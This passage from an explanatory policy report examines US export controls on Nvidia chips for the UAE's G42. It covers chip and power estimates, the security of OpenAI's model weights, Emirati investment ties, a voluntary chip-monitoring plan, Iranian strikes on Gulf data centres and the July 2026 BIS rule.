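It's also unclear how far Washington has endorsed the framework. G42 (2025) said in November that it had pioneered the framework itself and that the framework was approved under Commerce and BIS guidelines. When Commerce announced the same chip approval a day earlier, it did not mention the framework. It said that G42 had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and that BIS was "engaging with the companies" about them, which suggests they were still under discussion. Hawkins reports in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain* that the people who confirmed the approval to Bloomberg would not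 describe the conditions.

Sacks thought that diversion, at least, was easy to prevent, because someone could visit a data centre and "count the server racks". Patel and his co-authors also thought smuggling unlikely and favoured unannounced inspections. They wrote that software that reports a chip's location to Nvidia would not be enough, because anyone with physical access can fake the location. They were more worried about customers who hide their identity. Huawei had got most of the silicon for its own AI chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, by having another company, Sophgo, place the orders. TSMC had failed to notice, and a data centre operator in Abu Dhabi could similarly miss a Chinese tenant using a front company.

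### How many chips the campus needs

G42 waited six months for its first approval under the new arrangement. BIS licensed Microsoft and Oracle to use advanced chips in the UAE but left out Emirati companies. The Wall Street Journal reported that some American officials wanted to cut off G42's direct access. On 19 November, the U.S. Department of Commerce authorised G42 to buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)", according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Humain, a Saudi AI company, got the same allowance.

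Stratfor's *U.S. Approves Sale of Advanced AI Chips to Saudi, Emirati Tech Companies* (2025) described G42's allowance as 35,000 "servers", but the Commerce Department and Bloomberg both counted chips, which is far more plausible. A standard GB300 rack holds 72 graphics processors, according to NVIDIA, so 35,000 racks would contain 2.5 million AI chips, enough to fill the whole 5-gigawatt campus. "GB300" can also mean a module with two graphics processors, in which case G42's allowance would be 70,000 chips.

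The power needed follows from an estimate by the analyst firm TrendForce, which Nellis used to size the first phase. A rack of 72 chips draws about 140 kilowatts, or 1.94 kilowatts per chip. The first 200 megawatts would thus hold about 1,400 racks, or roughly 100,000 chips. The same sum gives the other figures:

| | Power for the racks | Chips | Compared with 500,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 approval | 68 megawatts | 35,000 | 7 percent |
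| First phase of Stargate UAE | 200 megawatts | 103,000 | 21 percent |
| All of Stargate UAE | 1 gigawatt | 514,000 | about one year's supply |
| Full campus | 5 gigawatts | 2.6 million | about five years' supply |

Cooling, storage and other equipment could bring the total load for the 35,000 chips close to 100 megawatts. If the campus's advertised power has to cover that equipment too, each chip accounts for about 2.9 kilowatts and the site can power about a third fewer chips, or 70,000 in the first phase, 350,000 in Stargate UAE and 1.75 million across the campus.

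The chips approved in November would fall well short of filling the first 200 megawatts, unless the larger reading of "GB300" is right. American partners could bring in the rest under their own licences. Talal Al Kaissi, the G42 executive who led its talks with Commerce, said the campus was "going to require a lot more", according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 secures Nvidia chips but says needs far more* (2025). G42's reported share of 100,000 chips a year would fill about 200 megawatts annually on the TrendForce figures, so G42 would need five years to fill Stargate UAE by itself.

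The risk depends on the number of chips exported. The Carnegie Endowment judged exports of tens of thousands of chips over two or three years to be manageable if the main aim was to keep frontier AI development in the United States. The November approval fits within that range, but half a million chips a year would exceed it.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, which draws on satellite images, company statements and chip availability, estimates that the first 200 megawatts will cost $7.6 billion and provide the computing power of 253,000 H100s. The full gigawatt would cost $37.9 billion and, with later generations of chips, provide about eight times as much computing for five times the power. Epoch AI's central estimate for its completion is January 2028. The UAE now plans to spread the campus over smaller, hardened sites after Iranian threats, according to Stan (2026) in *The UAE is splitting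 up its $30bn AI data centre*.

### OpenAI's weights

Stargate UAE is the part of the campus that G42 is building for OpenAI. OpenAI and Oracle would operate it, Nvidia would supply the chips, and Cisco would provide network security, according to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025). SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, is also a partner. Epoch AI thinks G42 probably owns the chips.

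OpenAI has not publicly said whether it will store its closed weights at the Abu Dhabi campus. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* promises computing for users up to 2,000 miles away and ChatGPT access across the UAE, but does not mention weights. But the partners advertise fast responses for nearby users, an advantage that would be lost if the models ran in Texas. So OpenAI probably intends to run at least some of its models in Abu Dhabi, which would require putting their weights there.

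If the partners keep to the announced division of work, OpenAI and Oracle will control the software, while G42 controls much of the physical site. That is awkward because, as Microsoft's Brad Smith had pointed out in 2024, nobody could yet keep weights encrypted while a model was running. Patel and his co-authors therefore recommended keeping weights in secure hardware that tenants' software cannot reach, vetting staff, and limiting how fast data can leave the building. The speed limit is simple and fairly effective. Two terabytes of weights would take about four and a half hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit per second, but more than eighteen days at a hundredth of that speed. Text answers to users need very little capacity, so a low limit might be tolerable, though it would not stop an insider from carrying out a drive.

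The partners have not disclosed whether OpenAI will use any such measures in Abu Dhabi, which models it will run there, who will hold the encryption keys or whether G42's staff may enter the rooms. It is also unclear which American rule would apply. In August 2026 senators were still asking the administration what standards it used to restrict exports of frontier models, according to the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026).

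A separate project also raises the question of control. Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that OpenAI and G42 are working on a version of ChatGPT for the Emirati government, fluent in the local dialect and possibly with restrictions on content. One person who worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would take a political line consistent with the monarchy's. OpenAI makes such versions by further training an existing model, which produces a new set of weights, and nobody has said publicly who would hold them.

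### MGX and the argument about shared ownership

MGX, a company that Tahnoon chairs, invests Emirati money in American AI. Mubadala and G42 founded it, and Soliman describes it as a $100 billion investment vehicle. In September 2024 it joined Microsoft and the American asset manager BlackRock in a partnership to raise $30 billion for data centres and their power supply, or up to $100 billion with borrowing. In spring 2025 it was preparing to put $7 billion into Stargate, the data centre programme that OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle are building in the United States.

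MGX also owns stakes in American AI developers. In 2024 it joined funding rounds in which all investors together put $6.6 billion into OpenAI, $6 billion into Elon Musk's xAI and $10 billion into the data company Databricks. It bought more OpenAI shares in October 2025, in a sale that valued the company at $500 billion.

Tahnoon also leads Judan, a financial group that agreed in March 2026 to buy 50.1 percent of Alpha Wave Global, a Miami investment firm with stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s Judan buys major stake in US AI investor* (2026). In November 2026, funds from the region were reportedly discussing a new financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion as OpenAI signed further agreements in Abu Dhabi (Lee, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, 2026).

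Supporters argue that these holdings make the UAE a safer host. An investor in OpenAI loses money if OpenAI's weights reach a Chinese competitor, and an American court can freeze data centres in Texas or New York. Xiao described the arrangement as "maintaining symmetry and trust at every layer". Brett McGurk had dealt with G42 as Biden's Middle East coordinator and was by then advising Cisco, a partner in Stargate UAE. According to the UAE Embassy, he asked how the United States could win the AI race without partners who had capital and energy and would "reinvest dollar for dollar" in America.

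Critics reply that Abu Dhabi's money buys influence over the companies that are supposed to enforce the rules. OpenAI needs tens of billions of dollars from investors, and it will find it harder to report a breach by G42, or to pull out, if Abu Dhabi is one of them. Microsoft has a similar problem because it owns part of G42 and also enforces G42's promises. Shared ownership gives the UAE a reason to protect the technology from China, but it also gives the American companies less reason to complain, and enforcing the UAE's promises depends on their willingness to do so.

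### The missile allegation

On 25 October 2025, less than a month before G42's chip approval, the Financial Times reported that American intelligence had linked G42 to Chinese missiles. According to Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*, spies learned in 2022 that G42 had provided Huawei with technology that then helped China extend the range of its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. Two sources said the technology included software to optimise the missiles' flight. American officials believed the upgrade would give Chinese pilots an advantage in a war over Taiwan.

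G42 called the report false and defamatory. The Financial Times' sources were unnamed and the intelligence is secret, so outsiders cannot verify either account. The report left open whether G42 knew that the Chinese military would use the technology, and the UAE may not have broken any law.

Some later accounts went further than the original. The Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* says G42 had reportedly provided "U.S. technology", whereas Middle East Eye describes the technology as G42's own. If the technology was American, G42 had already done what Washington feared it would do with chips. If it was G42's own, the episode is evidence of how closely the company worked with Huawei in 2022, before its break with China, but not that it leaked anything Americans had entrusted to it.

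In *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research group that favours a hard line on China, called G42's involvement unconfirmed. It still urged the administration to review the intelligence more closely and to consider suspending transfers to the UAE. Officials had debated the matter in 2022, and the Biden administration later supported Microsoft's investment and approved a sale of H100s. They may have found the intelligence weak, or may have decided that G42 was more useful as a reformed partner than as an outcast.

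### World Liberty Financial

Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, a company tied to Tahnoon agreed to buy 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, for $500 million. The Wall Street Journal revealed the deal a year later. According to Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee, who relied largely on press reports, at least $187 million went to Trump family entities up front and at least $31 million to the family of Steve Witkoff, a co-founder of the business. Witkoff was about to become Trump's Middle East envoy and had met Tahnoon in the UAE a few weeks earlier.

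Xiao and Martin Edelman, G42's general counsel, joined World Liberty's board, and another G42 executive became its chief strategic adviser while keeping his job at G42.

A larger transaction followed in May 2025, when World Liberty announced that MGX would use USD1 to pay for its $2 billion investment in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. USD1 is a token that World Liberty issues and promises to redeem for a dollar. The issuer of such a token holds the dollars behind it and keeps the interest. At 4 percent, $2 billion earns $80 million a year, of which the Trump family would be entitled to about $30 million, according to a Bloomberg estimate that the senators cite. The administration withdrew the Biden chip rule and announced the Abu Dhabi campus within about two weeks of World Liberty's announcement.

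The senators listed ten policy decisions that benefited the UAE and said the decisions raised the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme. At least the first item, the approval of G42's investment in Cerebras, is weaker than it looks. The press also reported a clearance at the time, but Cerebras's 2026 prospectus describes a withdrawn notice, not a ruling. The senators also call MGX "owned and controlled" by Tahnoon, although Mubadala, a state fund, co-founded it.

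World Liberty said that neither Trump nor Witkoff had taken part in the share sale and denied that the sale had anything to do with chips. Trump told reporters in February 2026 that he did not know about the investment and that his sons were handling the business.

The sequence of events does not prove that anyone offered chips for the investment, and no document or testimony made public so far shows it. The administration also had other reasons for what it did. It withdrew the Biden rule for every country, with support from Republicans who had opposed it all along, and it gave Humain as many chips as G42. But the conflict of interest does not depend on proof of a bargain, because while Trump's government was deciding whether to trust G42 with American chips, G42's chief executive sat on the board of a company that the president's family partly owned.

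## Monitoring, war and licence-free chips, 2026

G42 entered 2026 with permission to buy 35,000 chips for a campus that could hold at least fifty times as many. At the World Economic Forum in Davos that January, Xiao said G42 had spent more than two years establishing "a solid track record" as a partner to American companies, according to remarks later published by the UAE Embassy. Sacks appeared alongside him and described the UAE and G42 as a critical partner, according to a G42 press release (2026). Most of the evidence for G42's track record was private, but a month later the company offered Washington a way to monitor the day-to-day use of its chips.

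### How the monitoring would work

On 23 February G42 announced its "intent to develop and implement" a system for tracking the advanced American chips in its data centres. American officials would get a "common operating picture", a military term for a single display that everyone involved can see. It would continuously show where the chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. The announcement lists aims but gives no technical design, so outsiders have to infer some of the steps.

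G42 would first verify where the chips are and who physically controls them, which amounts to a permanent version of the rack count Sacks had proposed. It would also verify end users before giving them access to the machines, much as its existing know-your-customer checks are meant to do.

Once a customer's workload is running, G42 would track it down to the token, a word or part of a word that a language model reads or writes as one unit. AI companies already bill by the token. These records would show how heavily each customer had used a model, and on which cluster.

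The cryptography presumably makes this record hard to falsify. In a common design, a machine signs each entry with a secret key and adds a digital fingerprint of the previous entry. If someone deletes or changes an entry, the fingerprints stop matching and an auditor can see where. An American official could see on the display that a rack had dropped out of contact, or that a customer's use had suddenly risen tenfold.

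However, signatures protect a log entry only after the machine has written it. If a Chinese laboratory rents chips through a front company that passes G42's checks, the log will show an approved customer doing ordinary work. TSMC made that kind of mistake with Sophgo, and a tamper-proof record of the orders would not have prevented it.

Some misuse would also produce no tokens to count. An insider can copy a model's weights onto a drive without running the model, and simulating the airflow over a missile need not involve a language model. G42 would own the machines and install the monitoring, so officials would need an independent way to check that it covered every running chip.

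The UAE Embassy says G42 "is piloting" the system. Its page dates from July 2026 or later, so a trial was probably under way by then, but the evidence comes from the Emirati side. The embassy does not say how many chips the pilot covers or which American agency receives the data.

### Helberg's testimony

Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic growth, energy and environment, praised the plan on 24 February, the day after G42 announced it. He was the witness at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing, *Advancing National Security Through Commercial Diplomacy* (2026). The Gulf business site AGBI covered his testimony in an article republished by MEXC as *Washington praises G42 safeguards for advanced AI chips* (2026). Helberg called the system "unprecedented" and said it could give American policymakers "total transparency and assurance" that nobody was using G42's clusters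 in breach of export rules. If it worked, it could spread to the other members of Pax Silica, a State Department initiative on AI and mineral supply chains that the UAE had joined in January.

The plan was only one day old, so it was early to expect total transparency. Combs, in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*, quotes a more careful description from the same testimony, "a pilot for a potential model on a voluntary basis". The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* later reported that G42 was building the monitoring to Washington's specification. But if G42 volunteered, Washington may have no power to make it finish the monitoring. Helberg was also speaking only about clusters that G42 uses and owns, and BIS, not his department, enforces the chip rules.

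A Democratic congresswoman asked Helberg about G42's past ties to China. According to AGBI, he said that to the best of his knowledge they had ended after "very thorough due diligence", and that the UAE had taken "verifiable steps" whenever Washington raised concerns. His account fits what is known about G42's Huawei equipment better than what is known about its Chinese investments, which had moved to another of Tahnoon's companies.

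Democrats also pointed out that a company linked to Tahnoon had bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial. Helberg replied that the accusation depended on the UAE having obtained technology it could not otherwise have got, which he called "totally not true because we want to export AI chips". But a general wish to export chips does not explain who received them or when, and the same administration had made G42 wait for its chips.

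Helberg called the 500,000 chips a year discussed in 2025 "obviously substantial" and said he knew of no plans to authorise more.

### Data centres in a war

Soon afterwards the hosting offer faced a military threat that had little to do with China. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran, data centres in the UAE and Bahrain were among the first targets of Iranian drones and missiles, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). Amazon's servers in both countries went offline in early March and were still offline in July. That month a ceasefire collapsed, and Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain again.

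Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps also released a video threatening Stargate UAE. Just Security reports no strike on the site, and satellite images suggested that construction was continuing, though the war had almost certainly slowed it.

The war hurt the Gulf's main selling point, which was speed. By Just Security's figures, connecting a 100-megawatt data centre in the UAE took about 22 months before the war, compared with two years in the United States. A six-month delay would put the UAE four months behind. Just Security also assumed a 10 percent rise in construction costs, excluding computing equipment, and war insurance at 0.5 percent of the capital cost each year. On those assumptions, a data centre in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States. At 0.5 percent, war insurance for the whole of Stargate UAE, which Epoch AI expects to cost $37.9 billion, would come to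 about $190 million a year.

That estimate matters mostly to private investors. The Emirati state has strategic reasons to build the campus and could accept a lower return, but an American cloud company choosing between Abu Dhabi and Texas has less reason to accept one.

The plan to split the campus into smaller, hardened sites, which Stan attributes to a Reuters report in September, would limit what one Iranian missile could destroy. It would also make theft and diversion somewhat harder to prevent, because inspectors would have more buildings to visit and G42 would have more entrances to guard.

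Chips arrived slowly. In May Al Otaiba, the ambassador, confirmed that the UAE had received its first batch of advanced Nvidia chips and that more were on the way, but he gave no number. "We are not hedging," he said of the country's choice of American technology. According to Just Security, only this first batch had reached G42 before July. Nearly eight months after Commerce approved 35,000 chips, outsiders still did not know how many of them G42 had.

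Xiao had said in January that the first deliveries would bring the initial 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE online. In late October G42 still expected that in 2026 but had given no date, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). The first phase was probably not running by 17 November, when a newswire release, IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power Than the Country* (2026), described it as "supposed to be live this year". The UAE Embassy promises 500 megawatts in 2026, which looks out of reach unless it is counting other parts of the campus.

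Electricity is a longer-term constraint. The full campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

### The July 2026 rule

The war also strengthened the UAE's case for favourable treatment from Washington. The Next Web, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Tahnoon approached the White House directly after the fighting began. On 10 July a BIS rule took effect, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*. The rule cites the UAE's help in "Operation Epic Fury", the American campaign against Iran, along with the country's investments in the United States and its export controls.

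BIS moved the UAE out of group D:4 and out of D:3, the equivalent group for chemical and biological weapons. It put the UAE in group A:5, alongside India, South Korea and many European states. That would normally have ended the licence requirement for AI chips, because BIS enforces it only for countries in certain D groups and for companies with a parent in countries such as China. But BIS made an exception for the UAE, so AI chips going there still need a licence unless the final recipient and every end user are on a list of approved organisations.

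| Approved recipients | What they can receive without a licence | Expiry |
|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the defence ministry and armed forces | AI chips, and other goods under the Strategic Trade Authorization | None given |
| G42 and Core42 | AI chips | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | AI chips, and other goods under the Strategic Trade Authorization | None given |

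The Strategic Trade Authorization is a standing exemption for trusted buyers. It covers some military and space items, as well as equipment such as thermal cameras, which the American companies can use to guard their data centres.

The government agencies received a broader and longer-lasting approval than G42, although most of the public argument has been about G42. The list excludes state-owned companies and government contractors, which should stop a ministry from simply buying chips on G42's behalf after April. It does not exclude the security services that Tahnoon oversees, and the rule sets no limit on the number of chips that any listed organisation may receive.

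BIS issued the rule without public comment, as the law allows, and classified it as "not significant". It estimated that exporters would file about 50 fewer licence applications a year and save $950.

### The April deadline

BIS wrote that if G42 and Core42 "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, they will have to apply to keep their approval. It did not define a US company, which could depend on where a company is incorporated, where it has its headquarters or who owns it. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* (2026), interprets the phrase as meaning a company with its headquarters in the United States, but the rule does not say that. Elsewhere in the same document, BIS uses a precise test for Chinese companies, based on the headquarters of the company and of its ultimate parent.

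The condition also appears only in the explanatory part of the rule. Under the binding list, the approval expires automatically on 6 April unless BIS gives notice otherwise, with no exception for a company that has become American. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) gives the date as 10 April, which does not match the list. Even if G42 finds American owners in time, it will therefore still need BIS to act.

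If G42 stays Emirati, it can use the application process open to any company in the UAE. The commerce secretary consults the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser, and has 30 days to decide. Missing the deadline would mean G42 had to ask for permission again, as it did in 2025, but would not bar it from American chips.

MGX, Tahnoon's investment company, is not on the list and still needs licences. BIS said it "intends to favorably review" applications to export semiconductors and servers to the UAE that involve MGX. BIS can change this policy without rewriting the list, but the policy suggests that Tahnoon will have a second route to chips if G42's approval lapses.

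### Which safeguards still bind G42

Some controls remain law. Sellers still need a licence to supply any unlisted company in the UAE, and approval does not override Part 744 of the export regulations, which restricts dangerous uses and named buyers. Part 744 includes the Entity List, so a seller cannot use G42's approval to supply a Chinese company on that list. BIS also keeps an export control officer in the UAE. These measures work best when someone knows or can find out where the goods are going.

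The rule did loosen one part of Part 744 by exempting the UAE from some restrictions on supplying goods for missile systems. The change came less than nine months after the Financial Times reported that G42's technology had helped China's missiles. It covers use in the UAE and does not permit anyone to pass technology on to China.

Commerce cannot attach licence conditions, such as those in its November 2025 approval, to shipments that need no licence. Microsoft's contract with G42 remains in place but covers only what G42 gets from Microsoft.

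The new monitoring is voluntary. In 2025 G42 promised that its security was built "to meet and exceed license conditions", according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. That promise means much less now that G42 can buy chips without any such conditions until April 2027. G42 still has a strong reason to behave well before it asks for a renewal, but that reason would weaken if Washington made its licence-free access permanent.

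### The argument over the rule

The Just Security article objects most strongly to the loss of control over remote access. According to the article, the United States used export licences to limit Chinese customers' use of data centres in the UAE, and those licences no longer apply. The rule requires every end user of the chips to be on the list, but it does not mention customers who rent time on them over a network. Unless BIS treats those customers as end users, the main barrier to Chinese customers' remote access is G42's own checks.

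Remote customers are central to G42's plans. In October Xiao presented AI services as a possible export business for the UAE and said the planned infrastructure could reach about four billion people, according to EconoTimes. G42 named no overseas customers and did not explain how it calculated the figure. A company that sells computing across a region of that size will have to check many buyers, including resellers whose customers it does not deal with directly.

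Just Security's second objection is that the United States now has less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf to protect model weights. This applies to the American companies too, since they can also bring in chips without licence conditions. OpenAI has strong commercial reasons to guard its weights, but the government has given up one way to make sure it does.

Xiao has also shown interest in open models, which G42 can run without their developers' trust. In July G42 joined an alliance started by Nvidia, and he said that "frontier open models are essential" (Combs, 2026, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*). Control over chips matters more with open models because it is the only control left.

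Just Security argues that Washington got little in return, because the UAE appears to have made no new security commitments and no visible concessions over China or Russia. The article overstates the rule in places. It says that state-backed companies "like G42" can now buy millions of chips, but G42 and Core42 are the only Emirati companies on the list, and their approval lasts nine months. Still, the rule contains no new Emirati security commitment that would answer the article's main complaint.

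The Commerce Department said the change recognised the UAE's status as a major defence partner and its support for American security interests. Thani Al Zeyoudi, the UAE's foreign trade minister, told Bloomberg that the country was ahead of schedule on its $1.4 trillion of investments in America. According to The Next Web, he dismissed the security hawks who see Gulf chip exports as a route to China. These replies explain why Washington might want to reward the UAE, but not how anyone would detect a Chinese customer behind a front company.

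### Selling G42 to Americans

Press reports of a possible share sale began within days of the rule. On 15 July the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan relayed a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling some of its shares to American investors (*«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين*, 2026). In September Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that G42's executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies and were also considering a new company in the United States. G42 said it does not comment on confidential discussions, and no buyer had publicly emerged by early December.

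According to Just Security, Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will be "mostly owned by U.S. investors". If so, they expect Washington to judge the company by its shareholders, and G42 might keep its headquarters in Abu Dhabi. Under Morrison Foerster's reading of the rule, majority American ownership would not be enough.

An American parent company would give Washington more leverage. American courts could order it to produce records, and regulators could fine it or pursue its directors in the United States. A large American company as majority owner could also put its own people in charge of security and customer checks, which Microsoft cannot do with a minority stake and one board seat.

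But control of G42 would depend largely on who buys the shares. If several passive funds split 51 percent, Tahnoon's group could remain the largest shareholder with the other 49 percent and keep effective control. And if the buyers included Alpha Wave, the Miami firm that Tahnoon's Judan has agreed to take over, part of the "American" stake would belong to a company he controls.

BIS still decides who is on the list, so the rule does not fully support The Next Web's argument that ownership is attractive because it is "the only structure that does not need renewing". A sale would also leave the chips and weights in Abu Dhabi, within range of Iranian missiles and guarded by staff living under Emirati law.
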